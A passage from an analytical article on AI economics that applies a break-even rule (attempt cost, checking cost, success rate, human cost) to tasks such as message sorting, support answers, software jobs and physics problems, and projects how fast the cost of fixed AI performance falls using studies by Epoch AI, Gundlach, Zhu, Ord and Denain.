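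Measuring x requires someone to audit finished work from both methods without knowing which method produced it. Asking the workers isn't enough, because they can misjudge even their speed. Lijo notes that developers in a 2025 trial by the research group METR misjudged how AI affected their speed by about 40 percentage points. They took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, or 24% longer by Lijo's calculation of total hours.

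### How much checking to pay for

Checking every result thoroughly can take more time than it saves. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 18 minutes when 30% of drafts contain an error, 12 minutes at 10%, and less than one minute at 1%.

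The saving from a better model therefore depends on the old model's error rate. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% saves nearly 12 minutes per draft, but cutting it from 0.5% to 0.05% saves no checking time, because drafts with a 0.5% error rate were already not worth checking.

A company has to measure the error rate itself, because price lists and leaderboards don't show it. By Lijo's calculation, it would need to check 352 consecutive drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. At 12 minutes each, that is about 70 hours of checking, which belongs in the set-up cost.

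Token prices can fall much faster than the cost of checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that abundant computing drives down the cost of automating a task, but scarce human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. It also includes in that cost the time during which an error could still surface. An investor may need an hour to check an AI-written analysis of a company and then several years to learn whether it was right.

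Using another model as the checker saves human time, but its prompt has to give a realistic estimate of how often the drafts are wrong. In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewing short financial briefs, Lijo seeded errors in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. In a separate test, a cheap model's drafts had no errors, and adding the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the whole job.

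### Sorting a message

The next three examples use December 2026 list prices and invented but ordinary values for everything else.

Suppose a company wants to sort incoming messages by topic, and each correct label is worth 0.1 cents. A person who earns $20 an hour and takes five seconds per message would cost 2.8 cents per message, so without AI the messages would go unsorted. The value of a correct label therefore replaces h. If the AI labels 95% of messages correctly, the company can pay up to 0.095 cents per message.

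Each message takes 300 input tokens and 10 output tokens, with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Cost now | Price doubled | Price a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0035 cents | 0.007 cents | 0.0004 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.07 cents | 0.14 cents | 0.007 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.14 cents | 0.28 cents | 0.014 cents |

Luna is worth using at all three prices. Sol is worth using at its current price but not at double that, and Opus would be worth using only after a price cut. Even 100 reasoning tokens per message would add 0.1 cents to the cost of each message on Sol, making it too expensive.

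Having a person check every message isn't worthwhile, because one check costs 28 times what the label is worth. Checking one message in a thousand adds 0.0028 cents per message, almost as much as Luna's tokens cost. A $2,000 set-up cost takes about 2.2 million messages to recover with Luna and about 8 million with Sol.

On slightly bigger tasks, the cheap model can still be the better buy. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks of the kind researchers pay people to do online. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview got 78% right for an average of three cents per task, and the two best models got 82.5% right for less than 25 cents. At 25 cents per task, the extra accuracy is worth paying for only if a correct answer is worth more than about $4.90.

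### Answering a support request

A support employee takes ten minutes to answer a request and costs $24 an hour, so h, the cost of an employee's answer, is $4. For each request, an AI system running on Opus 5.5 reads 5,000 fresh and 30,000 cached tokens, writes 1,500, and costs 5.6 cents. An employee checks each AI answer in one minute, which costs 40 cents, and can use 60% of them.

The left side of the rule is then $0.46 and the right side is $2.40, so the company saves $1.94 per request. Doubling the token price lowers the saving to $1.89, and cutting the price by 90% raises it to $1.99. The saving would drop to $1.54 if the success rate fell to 50%, or if each check took two minutes.

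The company's bigger decision is whether to keep the check. Suppose it catches a wrong answer in 3% of requests. Dropping it saves, per request, 40 cents of checking and an average of 12 cents of work by hand (3% of $4), but the wrong answers reach customers. The company comes out ahead only if each wrong answer costs it less than about $17 in refunds and lost business. If 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to $44.

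The human cost also depends on who would otherwise do the work. In a customer support study that Lijo summarises, less skilled employees resolved 30% more requests per hour with AI assistance, while the most skilled became little or no faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. A company that sets h to the average employee's time may overstate its savings on requests its best employees handle.

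### A two-day software job

METR (2026) values skilled programmers' time at $150 an hour, so a job that takes two eight-hour days costs $2,400 by hand. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $100 in tokens, which is seven times what Amazon's figures imply for an average Opus 5.5 attempt on its coding tasks. Suppose also that a programmer spends three hours, or $450, writing the request and reviewing the result, and that half the attempts are good enough to use. Each attempt then costs $550 and saves an average of $1,200 in programmer time, for a net saving of $650 per job.

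The table compares the three tasks, using Sol for the messages.

| Change | Message | Support request | Software job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 cents | $1.94 | $650 |
| Token price doubles | −0.045 cents | $1.89 | $550 |
| Token price falls tenfold | 0.088 cents | $1.99 | $740 |
| Success rate falls by 10 points | 0.015 cents | $1.54 | $410 |
| Checking takes twice as long | – | $1.54 | $200 |
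| AI stops paying when tokens cost | 1.4 times as much | 36 times as much | 7.5 times as much |

For the software job, doubling the token price reduces the gain from using AI as much as lowering the success rate by four percentage points or adding 40 minutes of review. Choosing a model that saves $50 per attempt would make little sense if its code took an extra half hour to review.

A price cut can still make a borderline task worth giving to AI. At a success rate of 20%, the job doesn't pay when the tokens cost $100, but it pays by a small margin when they cost $10. At 15%, it doesn't pay even with free tokens, because reviewing the attempts costs more than the work they save.

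Under the rule, a failed attempt is worth nothing, but failed code often has some value. If a programmer could fix a failed attempt in one day instead of redoing the job in two, the saving would rise from $650 to $1,250.

### When no person would do the work

Some uses of AI do work that a company would never have hired anyone to do. For example, a company might have a model read its server logs every minute, day and night. This is worthwhile if the value of the monitoring exceeds its total cost. Paying people $25 an hour to do the same work would cost $219,000 a year, but the company doesn't save that amount if it would never have hired them.

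Suppose a company uses AI to check for serious faults once a minute, and each check takes 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens. The monitoring costs about $118 a year on GPT-6 Luna and $4,730 on Opus 5.5. The company expects a serious fault once in ten years. Each fault would lose it $50,000, and early warning would prevent half of these losses. The monitoring is then worth $2,500 a year, which is more than it costs on GPT-6 Luna but less than it costs on Opus 5.5.

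At today's prices, the project might pay for itself with Luna but can't with Opus. After a tenfold price cut, it could with Opus too. But someone has to look into the false alarms, and at $10 each they can cost more than the tokens. If the model raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, the false alarms cost $5,256 a year and the project loses money with any model. At one in ten thousand, they cost $526 a year.

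The chance of a fault and the share of losses prevented matter most here, and they are also the easiest numbers to inflate. A company can test its estimate of the share of losses prevented by replaying logs from past faults and checking how early the model would have detected them.

Many AI developers already use agents this way. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs that researchers gave them. A missed problem in a training run can waste a great deal of chip time, so these checks could be worth far more than their tokens cost, even though the agents fail at about one in five.

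### GDPval, with and without the review

GDPval is one of the few studies that measured all four amounts in the rule. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' results with a professional's without knowing which was which. Doing a task by hand took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86.

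Patwardhan and colleagues compare the cost of a professional with the cost of using AI by calculating three ratios. The naive ratio excludes the costs of review and failure, and by that measure GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional. In the other two, an expert reviews each result and either does the task themselves after one failure or keeps asking the model to try again. The attempt costs below are calculated from the naive ratios.

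| Model | Cost of an attempt | c + r | p × h | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | $86 | $45 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | $0.29 | $86 | $105 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | $0.75 | $87 | $127 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | $87 | $141 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A ratio below one means that using the model costs more than doing the work by hand. GPT-4o was the cheapest model, but it was the only one that lost money, because its results beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. With GPT-5, making tokens free would leave the one-try ratio at 1.18, while halving the review cost would raise it to 1.37.

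These ratios are probably too low in one respect, because they count an attempt as a success only if the expert preferred it to the professional's work. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing results, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic and most of the rest acceptable. If a company could use everything except the bad and catastrophic results, the success rate would be at least 82% and the one-try ratio would be about 2.4.

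The ratios don't account for catastrophic mistakes. In the same ratings, about 3% of the losing results were catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is up to 1.8% of all tasks, and one such mistake can cost more than many successful attempts save.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should succeed more often. But even a perfect model would be only about 4.2 times cheaper than a professional if someone still spent $86 reviewing each result. Lijo does the same calculation for time and finds that GPT-5 could be at most 3.6 times faster, compared with the "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement. Exceeding these limits requires faster review, or enough evidence to stop reviewing some kinds of task.

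### What agents cost per hour of human work

GDPval's average task cost less than a dollar in tokens, but long agent runs can cost far more. METR measures the length of task, in human working hours, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, and has published a chart of how this length grows with the money spent on each task. Ord used the chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* to work out what agents cost per hour of human work they replace.

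A human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour on the chart. At their most economical, the AI agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Their hourly cost rose sharply near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3's cost reached $350 an hour.

A 45-minute task costs $90 by hand, and half of GPT-5's attempts succeed, so each attempt saves an average of $45 in labor. The attempt costs about $10, which leaves $35 for checking, or nearly 18 minutes of an engineer's time. For a two-hour task, the agent's attempt costs $240, the same as doing the work by hand. Only half the attempts succeed, so using the agent loses money even if checking is free.

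Ord concludes that agents' hourly costs may be rising as they take on longer tasks, so agents may become able to do some tasks before using them is affordable. The evidence is limited. Ord points out that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on the older o1 and may be several times too high. The method can also overstate costs because the chart shows the budget allowed for each task, and an agent that succeeds early doesn't spend all of it. Looking for the most economical task length is still useful, since a buyer can split a long job into pieces of about that length.

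METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people become better value than agents. It suits open-ended work, where the question is how much to spend rather than whether one attempt succeeded. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated from their answers that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400, for each 1% improvement.

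METR then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent more than $10,000. The runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains did not hold up when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. Their horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, up to about $3,000. Beyond those amounts, the same money would have bought more progress if spent on people.

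Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a tenfold cut in token prices would lower the total cost of those runs by 9% to 27%. METR thinks that only about 70% of the best models' improvements were good enough for the contest to accept, and that its set-up wasted money on unnecessary experiments.

### Physics problems at $2 each

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows a much wider gap between AI and human cost. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. Agents worked on them without hints but could use the web and write programs. Assuming an expert's time costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $800.

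| Model | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | $0.75 | $1.39 |

DeepSeek costs the least per solved problem, but Astra is the better choice if an expert has to solve whatever the model doesn't, at more than about $3.60 per problem. Astra costs $1.58 more per attempt than DeepSeek and solves 44 more problems out of a hundred. Astra also cost half as much as Opus, despite its higher token price at launch, because it used less than a fifth as many tokens.

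Checking is harder than these figures suggest, because the study had a reference answer for every problem and a physicist doing new research doesn't. The experts also found subtle errors in several of their own reference solutions after Astra's answers differed from theirs. If checking an answer takes half a day, it costs $400, about 170 times as much as the attempt. Using AI still saves money, since the total of $402 is well below $784, which is 98% of $800. If the check takes as long as the original calculation, there is no saving.

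At a 2% failure rate, spending $400 to check each answer makes sense only if a wrong one would cost more than $20,000. For many calculations, a physicist could reasonably check less, or have a different model solve the problem again for a few dollars and look closely only when the answers differ.

The success rates come from a single run per model. The tasks were also well-defined calculations, and Chandra and colleagues stress that finding a good question and turning it into a calculation still takes a human expert. The $800 is therefore the value of one step in a research project.

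### Computer vision and the cost of building a system

These studies measure the cost of individual tasks. In an earlier study, *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how much work across a whole economy would pass a similar test. They focused on computer vision, in which software interprets images. Previous work had mostly estimated which tasks AI could affect. Their model adds the technical performance each task requires, the cost of labour, and a company's decision about whether adopting the system would pay, according to their summary for Brookings.

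The 2024 paper "Beyond AI Exposure" found that at the costs of the time, US businesses would choose to automate vision tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for such work. They would leave the rest to people, even where the technology was good enough.

That result depends on S/n, the set-up cost per task. If a custom vision system costs $100,000 and saves $2 per inspection, a factory with 50,000 inspections a year would recover the cost in one year, while a shop with 1,000 would need 50 years. Svanberg and colleagues expected automation to speed up if costs fell quickly or if one supplier served many companies.

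Language models mostly reach customers in the second way. The developer has already paid for training, so a small company can start with a few prompts. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate for language models today, but the method still applies. Connecting a model to its records, testing it and training staff may cost a small company more than it could ever spend on tokens.

### A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day

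OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October, at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the figure was just over $600 in mid-August. The increase is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

Whether spending $2,400 on agents is rational depends on what they add and how much a researcher's time is worth. The amount seems high because it is twice the $1,200 that a programmer at $150 an hour costs for an eight-hour day.

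OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a researcher's time is worth $150 an hour, a successful attempt at a three-hour task saves $450, and spending half an hour checking each attempt costs $75. At a 46% success rate, an attempt saves $207 on average before checking, so it is worth making if its tokens cost less than $132. At less than $132 each, spending $2,400 on tokens would mean making at least 19 attempts, which would take at least nine and a half hours to check.

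If OpenAI values the time at $500 an hour, or about $1 million a year, the limit rises to $440 per attempt. Six attempts, with three hours of checking, would then be enough to justify spending $2,400. Much of the spending may also go to work that nobody would otherwise do, such as watching training runs overnight. And OpenAI doesn't pay list price. If serving costs a quarter of list price, as SemiAnalysis's estimates imply, OpenAI spends about $600 to provide $2,400 worth of tokens, unless the chips could have served paying customers instead.

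The success rate also depends on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for serving models. If both would take a person equally long, an attempt at a check is worth about three times as much as an attempt at writing the code.

So the spending could easily be rational, but its size doesn't prove that it is, since the researchers presumably don't pay for the tokens themselves. OpenAI also tracks lines of code changed and the number of experiments, but both can rise without the research improving. METR makes this point about Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had increased merged code eightfold. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR advises caution about self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in its own survey.

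OpenAI could get better evidence by randomly assigning teams different AI budgets for several months. It would have to decide in advance what counts as a useful result, such as an improvement that another team can reproduce and that ends up in a released model. It would also have to count the time spent on checking and the chips used for experiments. Comparing budgets of, say, $600, $1,200 and $2,400 a day would show what the last $1,200 adds, which could be almost nothing even if the first few hundred dollars are an excellent investment.

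## Projecting when an expensive use will become affordable

Some uses of AI fail the break-even test only because the tokens cost too much. For example, monitoring server logs with Claude Opus 5.5 costs a company $4,730 a year but is worth only $2,500. The company can wait for prices to fall, and it can estimate the wait if it knows how fast the price of a given level of performance is falling.

### Measuring the price of a fixed level of performance

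AI mostly gets cheaper when a new model appears, because sellers seldom change the price of a model already on sale. The price cuts of summer 2026 were exceptions. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices and found that individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that list prices of closed models on the marketplace OpenRouter changed in fewer than 5% of months.

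Researchers therefore fix the performance and let the model change:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. For each date, list the models on sale that reach the score.
3. Multiply the tokens each model used by its prices to get a cost per question.
4. Keep the cheapest, and measure how fast that lowest cost falls.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) reports the results of this method on five benchmarks of mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. One of them is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model (o3-mini, judging by the release date). Just under 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop.

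Most of the declines they measured were slower:

| What they measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| A performance level when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Raising the fraction of the price left after one quarter to the fourth power gives the fraction left after a year. A 47% quarterly fall leaves 53% of the price, so four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, which is about a 13-fold fall (1/0.079).

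The GPQA example is far from typical. The price fell 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate, it would have fallen 47-fold over those 18 months. The period also ends around July 30, 2026, the day OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. If the final figure uses the new price, that cut alone accounts for a factor of five in the drop.

The 13-fold rate covers the period since 2023, according to the study's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

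### Why the estimates differ

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how the cost of a run changed over time at a constant score.

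On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. Epoch AI's average of 13 is within the AIME interval and just above the GPQA Diamond one, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures. Both studies also found that the cost fell fastest for mathematics.

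Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average across scores therefore depends on how many recently reached scores it includes.

Epoch AI's 2025 figures, now mainly of historical interest, showed a much wider range of price declines, from 9- to 900-fold a year. They tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and the fastest declines covered only the latest year of data.

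The lowest estimates come from studies of the whole market:

| Study | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter | 2024 to 2026 | About 3.3-fold |
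| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |

Zhu uses a hedonic index, a method that statisticians developed for products such as computers. It relates the prices of all models on sale to their quality and calculates how the price of a given quality changes. Zhu finds that this price falls by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The index includes expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid, and it ignores discounts for cached input, which matter a great deal for agents. It also stops just before the large price cuts of late July to September 2026.

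The two studies of cost at a given score are the better guide for a buyer who will switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. A buyer who stays with one supplier can expect prices to fall more slowly, and one who never changes models may see no decline. Zhang and colleagues find that developers stop serving a model version after about 16 months, so a buyer can't keep using the same one for long.

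### Where the decline comes from

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by comparing open-weight models with the rest. They assume that competition keeps the price of open-weight models close to the cost of the chips. On that assumption, a fall in open-weight prices reflects better technology rather than thinner margins. They then divide out the improvement in chips, which they put at 30% lower cost a year for the same performance. The rest they attribute to algorithms. Their figures give these factors, which multiply to the total:

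| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The factor for chips may be too low. SemiAnalysis found that serving DeepSeek R1 is 7 to 20 times cheaper on a GB200 than on an H100, a chip two or three years older. At 1.4-fold a year, chips would have improved only two- or threefold in that time, so some of the gain credited to algorithms may come from hardware.

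Chips can keep lowering costs for as long as manufacturers improve them, but customers benefit only if higher rents don't absorb the gain. The 40% rise in H100 rents in 2026 cancelled about a year of progress at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. Jason Li estimated in November 2026, on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. That should lower costs, but prices can stay high while demand exceeds capacity.

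Each algorithmic improvement cuts a seller's costs only once. A seller that has gone from 16-bit to 4-bit parameters can't make the same saving again. But researchers have kept finding new improvements, and none of these studies shows that they are running out of them.

If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the active parameters, it needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Models can't keep shrinking forever, but nobody knows where the limit is. Jean-Stanislas Denain argues in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small for strong general agentic abilities, however its developer trains it.

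A seller can lower its prices by giving up its margin, but only once. Serving customers cost Anthropic an estimated 17% to 41% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic cut its prices to cover only that cost, they would fall 2.4- to 5.9-fold, and it would have nothing left to pay for training. Prices falling 13-fold a year would drop that far in four to eight months.

Shrinking profit margins may explain why the price of a given performance level falls more slowly as the level gets older. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Two years after a level is first reached, its price is falling 4.7-fold a year, almost exactly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-value open-weight models (4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME). The match could be a coincidence, but it would make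 sense if the premium has gone by then and only technical progress is still lowering the price.

Competition also seems to have had sudden effects on prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of list prices since 2020, finds a break in the price trend in May 2024. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of later closed ones around that time. It also finds that the prices of open models fell less, and more evenly across quality levels, than prices overall.

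### The projection rule

If the cost of a task falls by the same factor every year, the wait is

years to wait = ln( current cost / affordable cost ) / ln( yearly fall )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A tenfold gap closes in ln(10)/ln(13) = 0.90 years, or about 11 months, at Epoch AI's rate. The table gives the wait in months for other gaps and rates:

| Current cost / affordable cost | 13-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
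|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 17 | 25 | 54 |
| 100 | 22 | 34 | 50 | 108 |

The 3-fold column shows what happens if algorithms keep improving but neither chips nor margins help. The last column uses Zhu's rate.

To make a projection:

1. Define the task and the success rate it needs, and find the cheapest model that reaches it today.
2. Measure c, the cost of one attempt with that model.
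3. Calculate the affordable cost from the break-even rule. It is p × h − r, the success rate times the cost of doing the task by hand, minus the cost of human checking.
4. Calculate the wait at two rates, such as 13-fold and 5-fold, and treat the results as a range.
5. Test again when a promising new model or a price cut appears.

The two-day software job costs $2,400 by hand, and reviewing each AI attempt costs $450. At a success rate of 20%, an attempt pays only if generating it costs less than 0.2 × $2,400 − $450, or $30. An attempt costs $100 today, so the price must fall 3.3-fold. That should take about 6 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, 9 months at 5-fold or 13 months at 3-fold.

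A better model can make a job affordable sooner than a cheaper one can. If the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, the affordable cost would rise from $30 to $750, and the job would pay at today's price. If the affordable cost is negative, the job won't pay however far token prices fall.

The most common error is to apply the rule to costs that don't fall with token prices. The log-monitoring project seems to need a 1.9-fold fall in the cost of Opus 5.5's level of performance, which takes three months if that cost falls 13-fold a year. But if false alarms cost $526 a year, only $1,974 of the $2,500 benefit is left for tokens, and the wait grows to four months.

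The rule also assumes a constant rate, but measured prices fall more slowly as a performance level ages. If the decline slows evenly from 66% to 32% a quarter over the first two years, a tenfold fall takes about 7 months from the day a model first reaches the level, and about 18 months for a level that is two years old. The faster rate therefore suits a company that wants this year's best performance at a tenth of the price, while 5-fold a year or less suits one waiting for an older level to get cheaper.

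If no model can do the task yet, the rule gives no date. It can only project how fast the cost will fall after a model first succeeds.

### How the rule would have done

The rule, applied to GPQA Diamond in January 2025 with a 13-fold annual fall, would have predicted a cost of 0.64 cents per question 18 months later. The actual cost was 0.04 cents, a sixteenth of the prediction. The rule would also have been too pessimistic about the cost of matching GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September 2026. Within three months, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score for about 15% of the cost per task, a 6.7-fold fall. The rule predicts a fall of at most 1.9-fold over that time.

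But these cases are well known because the falls were so large. In Zhu's index, prices didn't fall between January and July 2026. At 13-fold a year, they would have dropped 3.6-fold in those six months. A market-wide average isn't a strict test of the rule, but it shows that the decline can pause for half a year. The decline was also uneven, with half of the index's total change coming in two months, February and September 2025. Even with the right yearly rate, a projection can easily be off by several months.

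The evidence is thinnest for the kind of work that companies pay most for. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost fell 4.7-fold per year, but they have only 13 data points. The confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and a value below 1 means a rise, so the cost may have risen. Zhu found no clear decline in the cost of a completed task, but the data cover only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's set of cheapest models, which is too few to test the 13-fold figure.

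Models may also have seen some test questions during training, which would make new models look like better value than they are. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that one check could cover. Leaving out those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it made the estimated fall in prices much slower under two of three statistical methods. Denain adds that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

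A company can avoid much of this problem by measuring how fast the cost of its own tasks falls. To do this, it needs a private set of those tasks, on which it tests models every few months and records the cost of using the cheapest one that passes. If that cost falls from $1.00 to $0.40 in half a year, it has fallen 2.5-fold, and at that rate it would fall about 6-fold (2.5²) in a year.

In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira expects the total cost of real work, including retries and checking, to fall much more slowly than the cost of the tokens. This is probably right, so the rule projects only the token cost.

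**Subsidies.** Another reader, Nils H. Lehr, points out that investors have covered AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be subsidy. The accounts show that Anthropic's revenue in 2026 exceeded its whole computing bill, so subsidy is unlikely to explain its price cuts in general, but it could explain those of particular models or sellers. If a subsidy halves a price, ending it doubles the price. By the rule, that sets a buyer back three months if prices fall 13-fold a year, or five months if they fall 5-fold. This is a smaller error than choosing the wrong rate, but a use that only just pays would stop paying until the price fell back.

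### Ord and Denain on costs paid at every use

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress has caused a lasting rise in the cost of AI. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but if a model performs better because it reasons for longer, the extra reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier version of Sonnet it was probably built from. Developers create reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Ord estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote only as many tokens as the earlier model. He attributed the improvement that remained to this training and the rest to longer reasoning.

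| Benchmark | Gain from training, percentage points | Gain from longer reasoning, percentage points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so an answer could cost up to 30 times as much.

Ord adds in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that developers can't easily replace this reasoning with more training. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable while it was a tiny part of the training bill, but Ord thinks it now costs too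 much to scale much further. That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to get better results from more computing.

In a February 2026 reply, Denain accepts that the cost per use can be large at first but doubts that it stays large. The main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the low end of Denain's rough estimate that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

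Denain also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 too uncertain to rely on. It comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. In another study, a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as fast as an older one when given more computing power, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

Ord's comparison is good evidence that longer reasoning produced most of one model's gains in 2025. It doesn't show what the same performance will cost a year later, because Ord looked only at models that were new at the time. Denain's example addresses that question, but it compares only two models on one mathematics test, and costs have fallen fastest in mathematics. The Epoch AI study that followed in September makes Denain's reply much stronger, because it found that costs fell rapidly on all five benchmarks.

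Ord's argument is stronger for buyers who always need the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

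Whether the cost remains a burden depends on whether the buyer's needs change. Denain imagines a task that costs $50,000 when AI first succeeds at it. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, the fastest rate in Denain's range, the task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls 5-fold a year, the task costs $10,000 and then $2,000. A company that needs only that task can wait for the price to fall. But a security team whose attackers use the latest models may have to pay for the latest models too, and its bill can rise every year.

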